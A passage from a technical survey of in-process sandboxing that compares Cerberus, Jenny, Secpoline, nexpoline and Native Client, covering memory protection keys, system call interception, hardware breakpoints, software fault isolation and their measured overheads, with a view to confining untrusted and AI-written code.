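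This protection uses up keys quickly because each thread needs one for its copied arguments. In a test with the web server NGINX, nine threads and three domains used 14 of the 16 keys, and Schrammel and colleagues had to limit the server to eight worker threads. They suggest sharing a small pool of keys among threads, though calls would have to wait when the pool runs out.

### Garmr and Jenny

Cerberus was first published as Garmr. *GARMR* (Voulimeneas, Mechelinck and colleagues, 2021) reported two new weaknesses in Hodor, found that ERIM's rewriter failed on newer software, and proposed a design that sends only a few calls to a separate process. The 2022 version made this design easier to reuse. With Garmr, building sandboxes for ERIM and for XOM-Switch, a tool that makes code pages executable but unreadable, took 1,007 lines of code. Cerberus supplies a complete basic sandbox, and adapting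 it took about 55 lines for ERIM and 16 for XOM-Switch.

Jenny checks system calls inside the process, on the thread that made them. A 319-line kernel module intercepts the calls that the monitor has registered. If PKRU shows that the monitor made the call, the module lets it through. Otherwise, the module redirects the thread to the monitor, which decides whether to allow the call and, if so, makes it itself.

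Schrammel and colleagues built this module because none of Linux's own mechanisms suited protection keys. Seccomp, the standard filter, runs small programs in the kernel that can read a call's number and direct arguments but can't read PKRU or follow an address to a file name. Ptrace, the debugging interface, lets a separate process do both, but every intercepted call requires switching between processes.

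The benchmark compared interception methods on a system call that only returns the process ID, so nearly all the measured time was interception. When the call needed approval, it took 6.2 times as long with Jenny's module as without interception, and about 228 times as long with seccomp and ptrace together. When it didn't need approval, the module added 2% to the call's time and seccomp added 58%.

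The search of the Linux documentation also found dangerous calls that earlier work had missed. One lets a program advise the kernel about its future memory use, and some kinds of advice erase pages regardless of their protection key. The kernel can also expose protected memory when a program crashes, by writing the program's memory to a file called a core dump. Jenny forwards or refuses the dangerous calls. It also turns on a Linux setting that disables core dumps and blocks the special file that gives access to the process's memory. With this setting, Jenny doesn't have to check every file that a program opens, which earlier designs had treated as unavoidable.

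### Which calls Cerberus checks

The separate process in Cerberus is a tracer, which uses ptrace to stop the program at a system call and examine the call. Each stop is slow. According to Schrammel and colleagues, an earlier extension of ERIM that used ptrace to check the dangerous calls cut NGINX's throughput by 60%. Cerberus therefore adds a 79-line agent to the kernel, which sorts the calls before any reach the tracer.

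| Handling | System calls |
|---|---|
| Run directly | Every call that is not on the list, such as ordinary reads and writes |
| Checked by the agent in the kernel | Calls that open a file |
| Refused by the tracer if untrusted code makes them | `pkey_alloc`, `pkey_free`, `pkey_mprotect`, `ptrace`, `seccomp`, `modify_ldt`, `shmat`, `shmdt`, and `prctl` when it installs a filter |
| Examined by the tracer | `mmap`, `munmap`, `mremap`, `mprotect`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev`, `execve`, and calls that start a thread or process |

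Programs open files too often for the tracer to check each one, so the agent does it instead. It compares each file with a list of forbidden files, which currently contains only the file that mirrors the process's memory. The agent identifies files by inode number, the file system's internal identifier, so a link to a forbidden file under a different name doesn't bypass the check.

The tracer's response to the calls in the last row depends on the request. It refuses direct reads and writes of the monitor's memory. It scans any page that is about to become executable, and it never allows a page to be writable and executable at the same time. When the program maps a file into memory, the tracer copies the file's contents into private memory instead, so later changes to the file cannot alter code that has passed inspection. As a result, separately started programs can no longer share one copy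 of a library in memory. Jenny instead refuses to map a file as executable if the user could modify it.

Cerberus also blocks executable mappings that share memory with another mapping. This would break some older just-in-time compilers, which used such mappings to write code through one address and run it through another. Voulimeneas and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their tests, and they note that modern engines have abandoned the technique because it weakens security.

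To apply these rules, the tracer must determine whether the monitor or the untrusted code made a call. The value of the PKRU register shows which one did, but ptrace could not read this register directly when Cerberus was built. Cerberus's loader adds a page to the program containing a single instruction, RDPKRU, which copies PKRU into an ordinary register. The tracer points the stopped thread at this instruction, lets it execute once, reads the result and restores the thread's registers. The tracer also prevents the program from removing or changing the page.

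### Breakpoints for code that a rewriter cannot fix

Cerberus can use ERIM's rewriter to remove unsafe instructions before the program starts, but doesn't depend on it. The rewriter worked when Voulimeneas and colleagues repeated ERIM's experiments on Debian 8, the system used in the original work. On Ubuntu 18.04, it left unsafe instructions in the dynamic linker, the C library and the mathematics library, which most programs use.

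The Cerberus paper gives two reasons why unsafe instructions remained after rewriting. A rewriter cannot always tell which bytes in a file are instructions and which are data, and ERIM's rules did not cover every unsafe instruction encountered. The second reason weakens the ERIM paper's claim that its rules are complete. ERIM stayed secure because it refuses to execute pages that contain unsafe instructions. But this also blocked ordinary library code on those pages, so even trivial programs ended early.

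Hodor offered a way to run such pages safely. A processor has a few registers for hardware breakpoints, four on Intel's, and each can hold the address of an instruction. When a thread is about to execute that instruction, the processor stops it and informs the kernel. Four registers are too few for all the unsafe instructions in a large program, so Hodor moves them to the page that needs them:

1. The loader or kernel scans each page before it becomes executable. If the page contains an unsafe WRPKRU, it stays non-executable.
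2. When the program tries to run code on that page, the processor raises a fault.
3. The kernel sets a breakpoint on each unsafe instruction on the page and makes the page executable.
4. If the program reaches one of the breakpoints, the kernel ends it.
5. When another page needs the registers, the kernel takes them back and makes the first page non-executable again.

If a page contains more unsafe instructions than there are registers, the kernel runs the code one instruction at a time and checks each step. This is slow, so removing as many unsafe instructions as possible beforehand still helps.

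A breakpoint triggers only when an instruction starts at its exact address, so it works well for accidental byte sequences. The slides for *Hodor* (2019) give an example from the graphics program Blender, in which the WRPKRU sequence spans two harmless instructions. The breakpoint is on the first byte of the sequence, in the middle of the first instruction. Normal execution never starts an instruction there, so Blender runs without interruption, but a jump to that byte triggers the breakpoint.

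Voulimeneas and colleagues found three gaps in Hodor's version. Its published code didn't handle XRSTOR, the other instruction that can change PKRU. It didn't update the breakpoints when a program moved a page to a new address. It also set them only for the thread that had loaded the page. Each thread has its own breakpoint registers, so other threads could run the same code without triggering a breakpoint.

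In Cerberus, the tracer rather than the kernel manages the breakpoints. It covers both WRPKRU and XRSTOR, but lets an XRSTOR continue if it would leave PKRU unchanged. It also updates the breakpoints whenever a page moves.

Multithreaded programs required a different solution, because the tracer cannot change all threads' registers at once without first stopping the threads. Once a program starts a second thread, Cerberus leaves the existing breakpoints where they are. Every other page with an unsafe instruction stays non-executable. When a thread tries to run code on one of those pages, the tracer examines the next instruction. If the instruction would change PKRU, the tracer ends the program. Otherwise, it emulates the instruction and updates the thread's registers and memory.

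This emulation affects all the code on such a page, including harmless instructions, so a frequently used function would become very slow if it shared a page with an unsafe byte sequence. The emulator supports 170 x86 instructions, far fewer than the processor has. Voulimeneas and colleagues saw no significant slowdown in their tests of multithreaded programs, but they acknowledge that a program with several affected pages could slow down significantly. As alternatives, they suggest briefly stopping all threads to update their registers together, or using a process-wide monitoring feature planned for later kernels.

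Each thread of the program has its own thread in the tracer. While one tracer thread scans a page, the others hold back any system call that could change that page, which prevents a race between scanning and writing.

### What the checks cost

Voulimeneas and colleagues measured Cerberus on a workstation with a 12-core Intel Xeon Silver 4214 processor at 2.2 GHz and Linux 5.3.18. A second machine sent requests over a gigabit network to the web servers NGINX and lighttpd and the database Redis, each with one to three worker threads or processes. The table gives the throughput lost compared with the unprotected program.

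| What the keys protect | Programs | Keys alone | Keys with Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session keys in the OpenSSL library | NGINX, lighttpd, Redis | – | −1.29 to 1.34%, mean 0.47% |
| Tables for code-pointer integrity | NGINX | 1.55 to 6.54%, mean 3.87% | 2.23 to 6.20%, mean 4.10% |
| Shadow stacks, which hold protected return addresses | NGINX, lighttpd | −1.22 to 4.62%, mean 0.71% | −0.03 to 3.32%, mean 1.43% |
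| Unreadable code pages (XOM-Switch) | NGINX, lighttpd, Redis | – | −0.09 to 1.48%, mean 0.33% |

The second and third rows show the overhead of the checks separately from that of the keys. Cerberus added 0.2 percentage points to the mean in one case and 0.7 in the other. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from noise, since the standard deviation reached 1.75% in these tests and 2.67% in those with OpenSSL. With three workers, the servers could also saturate the network, which would hide some extra processor work. Garmr's published figures are identical and come from the same machine, so they don't confirm the result independently.

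The choice of programs also favours Cerberus. A server maps most of its memory and starts its threads early, then mainly makes calls that bypass the tracer. Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues point out in *Secpoline* that security-relevant calls may still dominate in programs that make many system calls, even when a design forwards only those calls. A runtime that frequently maps memory for new scripts, or starts a thread for each one, would stop at the tracer far more often than these servers did.

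Schrammel and colleagues tested Jenny on an Intel Xeon 4208 fixed at 1.8 GHz, with Linux 5.4. NGINX served empty files with eight worker threads. NGINX's running time did not increase measurably when the compression library ran in a separate domain. It increased by 5% when the password module also ran in a separate domain and could open only files in its own directory. The much slower version with seccomp and ptrace added only about 2% in the same test. NGINX evidently made too few intercepted calls for the interception method to affect its running time much, so this test is a poor measure of Jenny's speed.

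The tests of Jenny with command-line programs were more demanding. Its basic rules, which protect only the memory and the monitor, added no measurable time to video encoding, 6% to a `git status` command and 24% to a file listing. Stricter rules that confined the program to one directory required a check of every file operation. With these rules, `git status` took almost four times as long, while video encoding was still unaffected. Jenny started in 1.8 milliseconds, much less than the fraction of a second that a container needs.

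### What has to stay trusted

Like ERIM, both systems trust the kernel, the processor and the monitor's own code, and neither covers side channels such as timing. Cerberus also adds its tracer to the trusted computing base. The whole framework has about 11,000 lines of code, many times more than ERIM's library, and roughly 2,750 of them are for the emulator. A mistake in the emulator could give a thread the wrong register values, and one in the tracer's rules could let a dangerous call through. Having to control system calls as well therefore makes it harder to keep the mechanism small, as Anderson requires.

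The list of calls to check is also part of the trusted base. Cerberus allows every call that is not on the list, so if a new kernel version adds a call that can alter protected memory, untrusted code can use it until someone extends the list. The published list already lacks several calls that Schrammel and colleagues identified as dangerous, including the one that can erase protected pages. A developer can add a call with a one-line macro and a handling rule, but must first know that the call is dangerous.

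Jenny refuses unknown system calls by default, so a program that uses a new kernel feature fails instead of exposing the monitor's memory, and a developer can review the call before allowing it. Schrammel and colleagues recommend permitting only the few calls a program needs. This is practical for short AI-written scripts, which need few system calls if the host program supplies the functions they use, but harder for a development environment where an agent installs and runs arbitrary software.

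A new kernel can break a call gate's assumptions even if unknown calls are refused. Schrammel and colleagues based their analysis on the documentation of Linux 5.4. Jenny's call gate finds the correct PKRU value through the fs register, which ordinary programs could not change directly on that version. Since version 5.9, Linux can let them change it with a single instruction, and Jenny would then need another way to find the value. An operator therefore has to review both the list and the assumptions behind the call gates before moving to a new kernel.

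## Secpoline: a complete monitor inside the program it watches

Secpoline, which Sturm and colleagues released in 2026, runs its monitor inside the process of the program it watches. The monitor intercepts the program's system calls and protects itself with memory protection keys. It works on an unmodified Linux kernel, without the separate tracer process that Cerberus needs or the kernel module that Jenny needs. Secpoline assumes that the program may be malicious from the start, and may generate new code or jump to any address. This makes it the closest existing example of a reference monitor that shares a process with hostile machine code.

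Secpoline's monitor can also be large, ordinary software. Earlier in-process monitors could not safely use the standard C library, start threads or load plugins. A filter that compares a few numbers doesn't need these features, but a monitor that parses database queries or encrypts traffic depends on existing libraries.

### What a shared library leaves exposed

Developers usually add a monitor to a program by loading it as a shared library. When a Linux program starts, the dynamic linker loads the libraries the program needs and connects each function call to the right library. The LD_PRELOAD environment variable can make the linker load an extra library before the others. MonGuard (Wang, Yeoh and colleagues, 2020) uses protection keys to isolate a monitor loaded as a library.

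The keys protect the monitor's own data, but the linker's records must stay accessible because the program uses them too. A hostile program can influence the monitor by changing these records, without touching the monitor's memory.

| Shared state | Normal purpose | Possible harm to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic thread vector | Locates each thread's private variables | The monitor reads its variables from the wrong place |
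| Linker's tables of functions and loaded libraries | Connect function calls to library code | The monitor calls a function that the attacker chose |
| Environment variables | Pass settings to a new program | The monitor starts with the wrong settings, or doesn't start |

Linux can give the monitor its own copies of the libraries, but the linker and its records remain shared. A developer could try to find and protect each of these records, but Sturm and colleagues consider this unreliable because the records differ between library versions.

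A monitor that relies on environment variables can disappear even without an attacker. Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025), in *Clair Obscur*, describe this happening when a program starts another program with an empty list of variables, as their own test suite did by accident. Their system, K23, fixes this by intercepting each start of a new program and restoring the setting.

A static executable avoids most of these problems because it contains all its library code and needs no dynamic linker. Yang, Im and colleagues (2024) built a monitor this way in *Endokernel*. It passed 95.95% of the Linux Test Project's regression tests, so most ordinary programs should run under it. But the monitor's own code can't load plugins or use libraries that exist only in shared form, and it can't rely on the standard mechanism for thread-private variables, which the untrusted program controls. A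 developer who wants to reuse a large application as a monitor would have to rewrite much of it.

### Two programs in one process

Secpoline loads the monitor and the untrusted program as two separate executables in one process:

1. Secpoline's loader loads a dynamic linker for the monitor, which then loads the monitor and its libraries.
2. The monitor starts intercepting system calls.
3. The loader loads another dynamic linker for the program, which then loads the program with its own copies of the libraries.
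4. When the program asks to exit, the monitor cleans up and then ends the process.

The monitor is already active in step 3, so it also checks the system calls that load the program. From that step on, Secpoline treats the loader as untrusted. Before step 3 begins, the loader must therefore lose access to any memory it allocated for the monitor.

The monitor and the program use separate copies of the C library, so each has its own global data and its own heap, the area from which it allocates memory. They still share the processor's registers. On x86, one register points to the current thread's stack and another, fs, points to the thread's private variables. The monitor keeps its own values for both registers and switches to them whenever it takes control.

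The monitor finds those values through a third register, gs, which keeps its value while the program runs. If the program changed gs, the monitor would look for its data in the wrong place, so the monitor blocks system calls that would change it. The unprivileged instruction `wrgsbase` can also change gs, so Secpoline blocks that instruction with code inspection and hardware breakpoints.

The monitor's libraries also cause problems because they weren't designed to share a process with the program being monitored. When a library allocates memory, for example, the new pages need the monitor's protection key, but the library doesn't assign it. A library might also block a signal that Secpoline needs to intercept system calls.

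Secpoline uses a small second monitor, the meta-monitor, to intercept the first monitor's own system calls. The meta-monitor assigns the right key to new pages, scans new code and keeps the necessary signal enabled. Secpoline's developers had to write the meta-monitor's system calls by hand so that they would not trigger another interception. This was manageable because the meta-monitor makes few calls and contains no code from outside libraries. Once the first monitor approves a call from the program, it carries out that call without involving the meta-monitor.

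### Catching every system call

The program must not be able to make a system call without going through the reference monitor. Programs on 64-bit x86 normally make system calls with the two-byte instruction `syscall`. ERIM removes every unapproved copy of WRPKRU, but doing the same for `syscall` would be harder because a two-byte sequence appears by accident far more often than WRPKRU's three-byte sequence. In random bytes, a given pair occurs about once every 65,536 positions.

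*Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Kaoudis and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to leave these instructions in place. Its system, nexpoline, uses a Linux feature called Syscall User Dispatch. Each thread has a selector, a byte in memory that the kernel reads at every system call. If the selector is set to block, the kernel sends the thread a signal instead of carrying out the call. This feature provides no security by itself, because the program could change the byte.

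In nexpoline, the selector is on a page that the program can read but not write. A call gate opens the monitor's memory, sets the selector to allow, and runs the monitor. Before returning, it sets the selector back to block and closes the memory. The program can still jump to any `syscall` instruction, including one in the monitor's own code, but the kernel will not carry out the call.

For kernels that support protection keys but not Syscall User Dispatch, nexpoline has a version based on the seccomp filter. Before each call, it places a `syscall` instruction at a new random position in an unreadable region, and the filter accepts only calls from that region. The rest of the region contains instructions that end the program if it jumps to them. This protection depends on chance, so the region must be large compared with the number of active threads.

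Sending a signal for every system call would be slow. Secpoline avoids most signals with lazypoline, a method that Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, in *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, developed for programs that are not hostile:

1. When the program executes a `syscall` instruction for the first time, the kernel blocks the call and sends a signal to the monitor's handler.
2. The handler replaces the instruction with `call rax`, which is also two bytes long.
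3. The monitor checks the call and, if it approves, carries it out.
4. The next time the program reaches the same place, `call rax` goes straight to the monitor without a signal.

The replacement works because Linux programs put a system call's number in the register rax before making the call. These numbers are small, so `call rax` jumps to an address between 0 and roughly 500. Lazypoline fills that range with instructions that lead to the monitor. Although the replacement changes code after its inspection, it cannot create a WRPKRU or XRSTOR instruction, because the new bytes, FF D0, do not occur in WRPKRU or in the opcodes of XRSTOR.

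This method also covers code that appears while the program runs, such as the output of a just-in-time compiler. Jacobs and colleagues tested it with a compiler that generates and immediately runs a small C program. Their tool caught a system call in the new code that an earlier tool, which scans only at startup, missed.

When a signal was used to intercept every call, a system call that does nothing took 20.8 times as long as it did without interception. Rewriting reduced this to 2.38 times as long. Much of the remaining overhead comes from saving the processor's vector registers, which some programs expect a system call to leave unchanged. When the registers were not saved, the call took 1.66 times as long.

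Yang, Kaoudis and colleagues measured complete calls in processor cycles, including nexpoline's security checks. They used an Intel i7-1165G7 at 2.8 GHz.

| Method | `getpid` (returns the process ID) | `open` (opens a file) | `mmap` (maps memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interception | 215 | 2,435 | 801 |
| nexpoline | 457 | 3,385 | 2,741 |
| A signal for every call | 5,201 | 12,398 | 7,583 |
| Separate process with ptrace | 33,072 | 38,103 | 36,184 |

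The call gate and the selector account for about 250 of nexpoline's cycles. The other two calls take more cycles because nexpoline makes an extra system call for each, one to assign a protection key to newly mapped memory and one to check that an opened file isn't the special file that exposes the process's memory.

Gómez Moreno and colleagues found three faults in how lazypoline rewrites a running program. It didn't guarantee that both bytes of an instruction changed at once, so another thread could execute a half-changed instruction. It relied on assumptions when it restored a page's permissions. And if an attacker made the program jump to data that happened to contain the bytes of `syscall`, lazypoline would overwrite that data. K23 avoids these problems by rewriting only once, at startup, and only at places that a trial run has confirmed. The kernel still catches all other calls. Secpoline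 rewrites while the program runs, so an operator should check that their version fixes these faults.

A program can make some requests to the kernel without executing a `syscall` instruction for each one. With io_uring, for example, it writes requests into a queue that it shares with the kernel. Yang, Kaoudis and colleagues recommend intercepting the call that sets up the queue, because a monitor that checks only individual system calls would miss the requests in the queue.

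### Never opening both memories together

Once the monitor has control, it often has to read the program's memory, for instance to check a file name. Trusted code in ERIM and nexpoline can access all memory while it runs, but Secpoline's monitor can normally access only its own memory. Sturm and colleagues took the idea for this restriction from a processor feature that stops the Linux kernel from accidentally using a program's memory.

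Secpoline uses three protection keys. One is for the program's memory and one for the monitor's private memory. The remaining key is for memory that the program can read but not change. The access rights to the two main regions depend on what is running:

| Situation | Program's memory | Monitor's private memory |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | open | closed |
| The monitor runs | closed | open |
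| The kernel carries out an approved call for the program | open | closed |

When the monitor needs data from the program, it copies the data into protected memory with a special function and works only with the copy, as Jenny does.

This policy limits the damage from bugs in the monitor. If a bug makes the monitor follow a pointer into the program's memory, the access causes a fault, so an attacker can't supply false data there. The policy also exposes accidental sharing. If the developers overlooked a record that both sides use, the monitor crashes when it tries to read the record, rather than using data that the program may have changed. The policy doesn't protect against data that the monitor copies deliberately, so a malformed file name or database query could still take control of the monitor through a flaw in its parser.

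The changing rights also protect against misuse of the kernel. Suppose the program asks to write a buffer to a file but gives an address in the monitor's memory. If the kernel carried out the call with the monitor's rights, it would copy a secret into the file. A monitor could prevent this by checking the buffer's address range against a list of its own regions, but it would have to keep that list up to date while other threads map and unmap memory.

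Secpoline avoids this comparison by having the monitor change PKRU before it makes the call, so that only the program's memory is open. If the buffer's page has the monitor's key, the kernel fails to read it and returns the error code EFAULT ("bad address"), which the program receives as an ordinary error. The monitor can also test an address itself by opening only the program's memory and trying to read the page. A fault shows that the page doesn't belong to the program.

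Jenny lowers its rights in the same way, and nexpoline can too, which adds about 60 cycles. Nexpoline must also protect the instruction that restores the monitor's rights after the call, because the program could jump to it directly. It sets a flag in protected memory before lowering its rights and ends the program if the flag is missing afterwards.

Lowering the rights works only for system calls that respect PKRU. For calls that ignore it, such as those intended for debuggers, Secpoline needs explicit rules like those in Cerberus.

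### Guarding the keys without a tracer

Like Cerberus, Secpoline uses movable hardware breakpoints to stop instructions that could open the monitor's memory. Cerberus sets them from its tracer process, while Secpoline sets them from within the process it monitors, using `perf_event_open`, a Linux system call for performance monitoring.

The monitor's code then needs the same treatment as the program's, because the program can jump into it. Secpoline makes pages with unsafe instructions, including the monitor's, non-executable until the breakpoints are in place. The small region of code that handles the resulting faults must always stay executable, or each fault would cause another. Any unsafe instructions in that region need permanent breakpoints, which leaves fewer for the rest of the process.

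In a program with several threads, a new breakpoint has to be active in all of them before the page becomes executable. Secpoline briefly stops all threads, sets the breakpoints in each and then lets them continue, whereas Cerberus emulates the instructions on such pages. Sturm and colleagues report that this situation did not arise in the programs Voulimeneas and colleagues tested, but did arise in some of their own tests, where the pauses added little to the total running time.

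When a signal arrives, Secpoline makes the kernel save the thread's registers on a protected stack, as Jenny does, and then runs the program's signal handler on the ordinary stack. If another signal arrives while the handler is running, the kernel could overwrite the first set of saved registers. Secpoline prevents this by temporarily excluding the part of the protected stack already in use. Yang, Im and colleagues had identified such nested signals as a gap in Jenny.

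### Speed compared with nexpoline and Cerberus

Sturm and colleagues ran their main tests on a 12-core Intel Core i7-12700 at 2.1 GHz with 32 gigabytes of memory and Linux 6.12. They compared Secpoline and nexpoline on three programs. The table shows how much longer each program took with each monitor than with none.

| Program and task | Secpoline | nexpoline |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, a benchmark with many small reads and writes | 8.8% | 12.97% |
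| zip, compressing the Linux source code | 1.88% | 3.12% |
| curl, downloading a one-gigabyte file from the same machine | 25.86% | 33.67% |

The differences depend mostly on how often each program makes system calls. Zip makes the fewest per second because it spends much of its time compressing. Curl makes the most, including more than 196,000 calls to install signal handlers during a single download. Sturm and colleagues chose curl as a worst case. A slower network would probably hide much of curl's overhead, since curl would spend more time waiting for data.

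Secpoline was somewhat faster than nexpoline in all three tests, even though its monitor can run much more complex code. Sturm and colleagues say it handles individual system calls faster because it lowers the monitor's rights instead of comparing addresses. These results are for two particular prototypes. Both were much faster than strace, a debugging tool that intercepts system calls from a separate process.

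Sturm and colleagues compared Secpoline with Cerberus on two web servers. They first had to adapt Cerberus's kernel changes, written for Linux 5.3 and 5.4, to version 6.12. They ran the client and server on separate cores of the same machine and averaged ten runs for each setting.

Lighttpd served almost as many requests under Cerberus as it did unprotected, which agrees with Cerberus's original results. Cerberus lets all of lighttpd's frequent system calls run directly, while Secpoline intercepts them, so Secpoline has no natural advantage on such a server.

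Apache under Cerberus often served about half as many requests as it did unprotected. Most of the loss came from `mmap`, which Apache calls often. Cerberus sends each `mmap` call to its tracer, while Secpoline checks it on the same thread.

The cycle counts for nexpoline help explain the size of the effect. `mmap` took 36,184 cycles when ptrace intercepted it and 2,741 with nexpoline's in-process check. These figures come from a different processor and don't measure Cerberus or Secpoline directly, but a thirteenfold difference would slow any program that maps memory for many of its requests.

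The Apache result confirms that Cerberus's low overhead depends on the choice of programs. But Sturm and colleagues did not test a language runtime that often loads new scripts, and a just-in-time compiler would increase the overhead by requiring frequent code scans.

### Existing applications as monitors

To test whether a monitor could include existing software, Sturm and colleagues put two large applications inside Secpoline. One was Falco, a tool that checks a program's system calls for signs of intrusion. Falco normally receives these calls from its own kernel module. In Secpoline, the monitor places them in a queue for an unmodified Falco engine, which runs on a protected thread. Connecting Falco took 164 lines of code for a plugin and about 100 for the rules that forward the calls.

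Running Falco this way made zip take about 5.8% longer to compress the Linux source. This test used a newer machine, with a 24-core Intel Core Ultra 9 285K and Linux 6.17. The design removes Falco's module from the kernel, where a mistake could compromise the whole machine. But because Falco reads from a queue, it may detect a harmful call only after the kernel has carried it out. To prevent the call, an operator needs a rule in the monitor that runs before the call.

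The other application was ProxySQL, which sits between a program and a database. It can check queries, log in to the database and cache the results of frequent queries. It has more than two million lines of code and loads many of its parts as plugins, which would make it very hard to turn into a static executable. Running it inside Secpoline required changes to 22 lines of its build files and 14 lines of C code.

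Another 350 lines of code speed up communication between the program and ProxySQL. The two normally exchange data through a network connection on the same machine, which requires the kernel to copy each message. Secpoline detects when they try to connect and passes the data through memory instead.

In the test, a single-threaded client spent 300 seconds querying a MySQL database with eight tables of one million rows each. The client completed 50.53% more transactions with ProxySQL inside Secpoline than with ProxySQL in a separate process, and the average delay was 67.22% as long. These gains come from the shortcut through memory, and the measurements already account for the overhead of intercepting the client's other calls. The client communicated with its monitor constantly, so a program that rarely used the database would gain little.

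This arrangement suits AI-written code that needs to query a database but should not have its password. The monitor could keep the password in its protected memory, check each query and return only the permitted results.

### How far the security claim goes

Sturm and colleagues collected sixteen classes of attacks on protection-key sandboxes from earlier research. These include the attacks that Cerberus and Jenny address, such as those that misuse memory-mapping calls, alter signal data or change arguments after a check. For most classes, they wrote a working attack or adapted an existing one, and Secpoline stopped every attack they ran. Some classes were too broad for a single example to prove much, so for those they explained why the design should prevent the attacks.

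One such class arises when the monitor's records differ from the kernel's. For example, if another thread closes a file and the kernel gives its number to a different file, the monitor would apply the old file's rule to the new one. Secpoline uses locks to keep its records consistent with the kernel's. Endokernel also applies the stricter of the old and new rights while a change is in progress.

Secpoline's developers chose and ran these tests, which cover only known attacks. Each new study has found gaps in earlier systems. Yang, Im and colleagues, for instance, discovered that a network call could pass the kernel's check of the protection keys and still let a driver read the memory later, after the page had become protected. Refusing that form of the call fixes the problem. They found it by examining the kernel functions that can access memory without checking the keys and tracing which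 system calls use them. This method is more systematic than reading each system call's documentation, but someone has to repeat it when the kernel changes.

Secpoline's guarantees also assume that the processor, the kernel and the monitor contain no exploitable bugs. The guarantees do not cover side channels, such as timing, or denial of service, so hostile code may crash the process or use up its resources.

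The assumption about the monitor is the hardest to justify. Secpoline has 5,769 lines of C, C++ and assembly code, about ten times as many as ERIM's library and half as many as Cerberus. Anderson requires a mechanism small enough to test completely, and few teams could do that even for Secpoline alone. Putting ProxySQL inside the monitor adds more than two million lines of trusted code, all of which can access the monitor's private memory. A bug in how ProxySQL reads a query could expose the policy and every secret the monitor holds. An operator can reduce this risk by putting only the necessary checks in the monitor and running complex software in another process when its speed matters less.

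## Native Client and Lightweight Fault Isolation: checking all machine code before it runs

Protection keys leave the untrusted code's instructions almost unchanged, so ERIM, Cerberus and Secpoline need other ways to stop that code from executing WRPKRU or making dangerous system calls. Software fault isolation (SFI) restricts the instructions themselves. A compiler or rewriter adds a guard to every load, store and jump that could reach outside an assigned region of memory. A small program called a verifier checks the machine code before it runs. SFI needs no special memory hardware and can forbid system call instructions altogether, but the guards slow the untrusted code the whole time it runs.

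### Forcing an address back into its region

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way for programs such as databases to load third-party extensions without letting a faulty one corrupt the rest of the program. The method divides the address space into segments, each containing addresses that share the same upper bits, and gives every extension one segment for code and another for data. A verifier can check instructions with fixed targets before the code runs. Instructions that take their target from a register need a guard, because the register's value depends on what the program does.

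One kind of guard compares the upper bits of the address with those of the segment and stops the program if they differ. This takes four extra instructions and lets the developer see where the fault occurred. Address sandboxing takes only two extra instructions, one to clear the upper bits and one to set them to the segment's own. It doesn't detect wrong addresses, but it confines any damage to the extension's segment.

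For example, suppose the untrusted code's 4 GiB region starts at `0x5_00000000` and the monitor's memory starts at `0x7_00000000` (the underscore only separates the last eight digits). Since 4 GiB is 2³² bytes, the lower 32 bits of an address, its last eight hexadecimal digits, give the position within a region. A reserved register holds the base address of the untrusted code's region. The guard adds only the lower 32 bits of the requested address to this base.

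| Requested address | Lower 32 bits | Address after the guard |
|---|---|---|
| `0x5_00402010`, in the code's own region | `00402010` | `0x5_00402010` |
| `0x7_00402010`, in the monitor's memory | `00402010` | `0x5_00402010` |

A valid address stays the same, while the address aimed at the monitor becomes one about 4 MiB into the code's own region. The largest offset, `FFFFFFFF`, gives the last byte of the region, so no resulting address is past the end.

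Hostile code could try to skip the guard by jumping straight to the store after it. Wahbe and colleagues prevented this with dedicated registers, which only the guards may change. The store takes its address from one of these registers, which still holds an earlier, valid address if the code skips the guard. Taking five registers away from the compiler slowed programs by only 0.4% on average.

On a DECstation, a workstation of the time, guards on stores and jumps slowed a set of C programs by 4.3% on average. Guarding loads as well, which is necessary if the monitor holds secrets, raised the overhead to 21.8%. A call between regions took 1.11 microseconds, compared with 205 microseconds to send a byte to another process and back. When the database POSTGRES ran user-written functions for geometric data, guards on stores and jumps slowed four queries by 1.7 to 5.7%. Wahbe and colleagues estimated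 that separate processes would have slowed them by 19 to 39%.

### Native Client's bundles and masked jumps

McCamant and Morrisett write in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the 1993 technique worked only on RISC processors, which have simple, regular instructions. On x86, code can jump into the middle of an instruction, so a verifier that reads from the beginning may miss what runs. Morrisett told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading was infeasible, and that the solution was to force the instructions into a fixed alignment.

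Google used this idea in Native Client, which let websites run compiled programs in the browser. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, gave seven rules for acceptable programs. They have these main effects:

- The code consists of 32-byte bundles, and no instruction crosses from one bundle into the next.
- The verifier can find every valid instruction by reading straight through from the start, and every jump with a fixed target leads to one of these instructions.
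- Before a jump to an address in a register, an extra instruction clears the last five bits of the address. The jump can then lead only to the start of a bundle. For example, it changes the target `0x10037` to `0x10020`.
- The masking instruction and its jump are in the same bundle, and no other jump may lead to the point between them.
- Nothing can change the code after it has loaded.

The verifier also rejects certain instructions, including system calls and the ordinary return instruction. A return takes its target from the stack, where another thread could change it after a check, so the compiler replaces each return with a masked jump through a register.

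Yee and colleagues proved that these rules prevent a program from reaching an unchecked instruction. After each instruction, a program can only continue to the next one, jump to a fixed target, or jump to an address in a register. In each case, the rules ensure that it arrives at an instruction the verifier has checked. Nothing can jump to a forbidden byte sequence inside a longer instruction, so the sequence is harmless. ERIM has to rewrite such sequences because it lets untrusted code jump anywhere.

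The 2009 version of Native Client confined loads and stores with the segment hardware of 32-bit x86 processors, so only jumps needed software guards. Yedidia (2024) notes in *Lightweight Fault Isolation* that Google later used software guards in place of segment hardware for Arm and 64-bit x86. The 64-bit x86 version reserved 44 GiB of addresses for each sandbox, which limited a process to fewer than 3,000 sandboxes, though in practice Native Client never ran more than one per process.

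Native Client's trusted runtime shared a process with the untrusted program. The program called the runtime through short entry sequences at the beginning of the program's region. The loader placed each sequence at a bundle boundary because a masked jump could reach any such boundary. On one Linux machine, a call to the runtime took 156 nanoseconds, compared with 138 for a simple system call. Google also ran each program in its own process and filtered that process's system calls, in case the inner protection failed.

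On the SPEC2000 benchmarks, Native Client slowed programs by about 5% on average and 13% at worst. Most of the larger slowdowns came from the alignment rather than the masking. Padding the bundles made one program 57% larger, and larger code fits less well in the processor's instruction cache.

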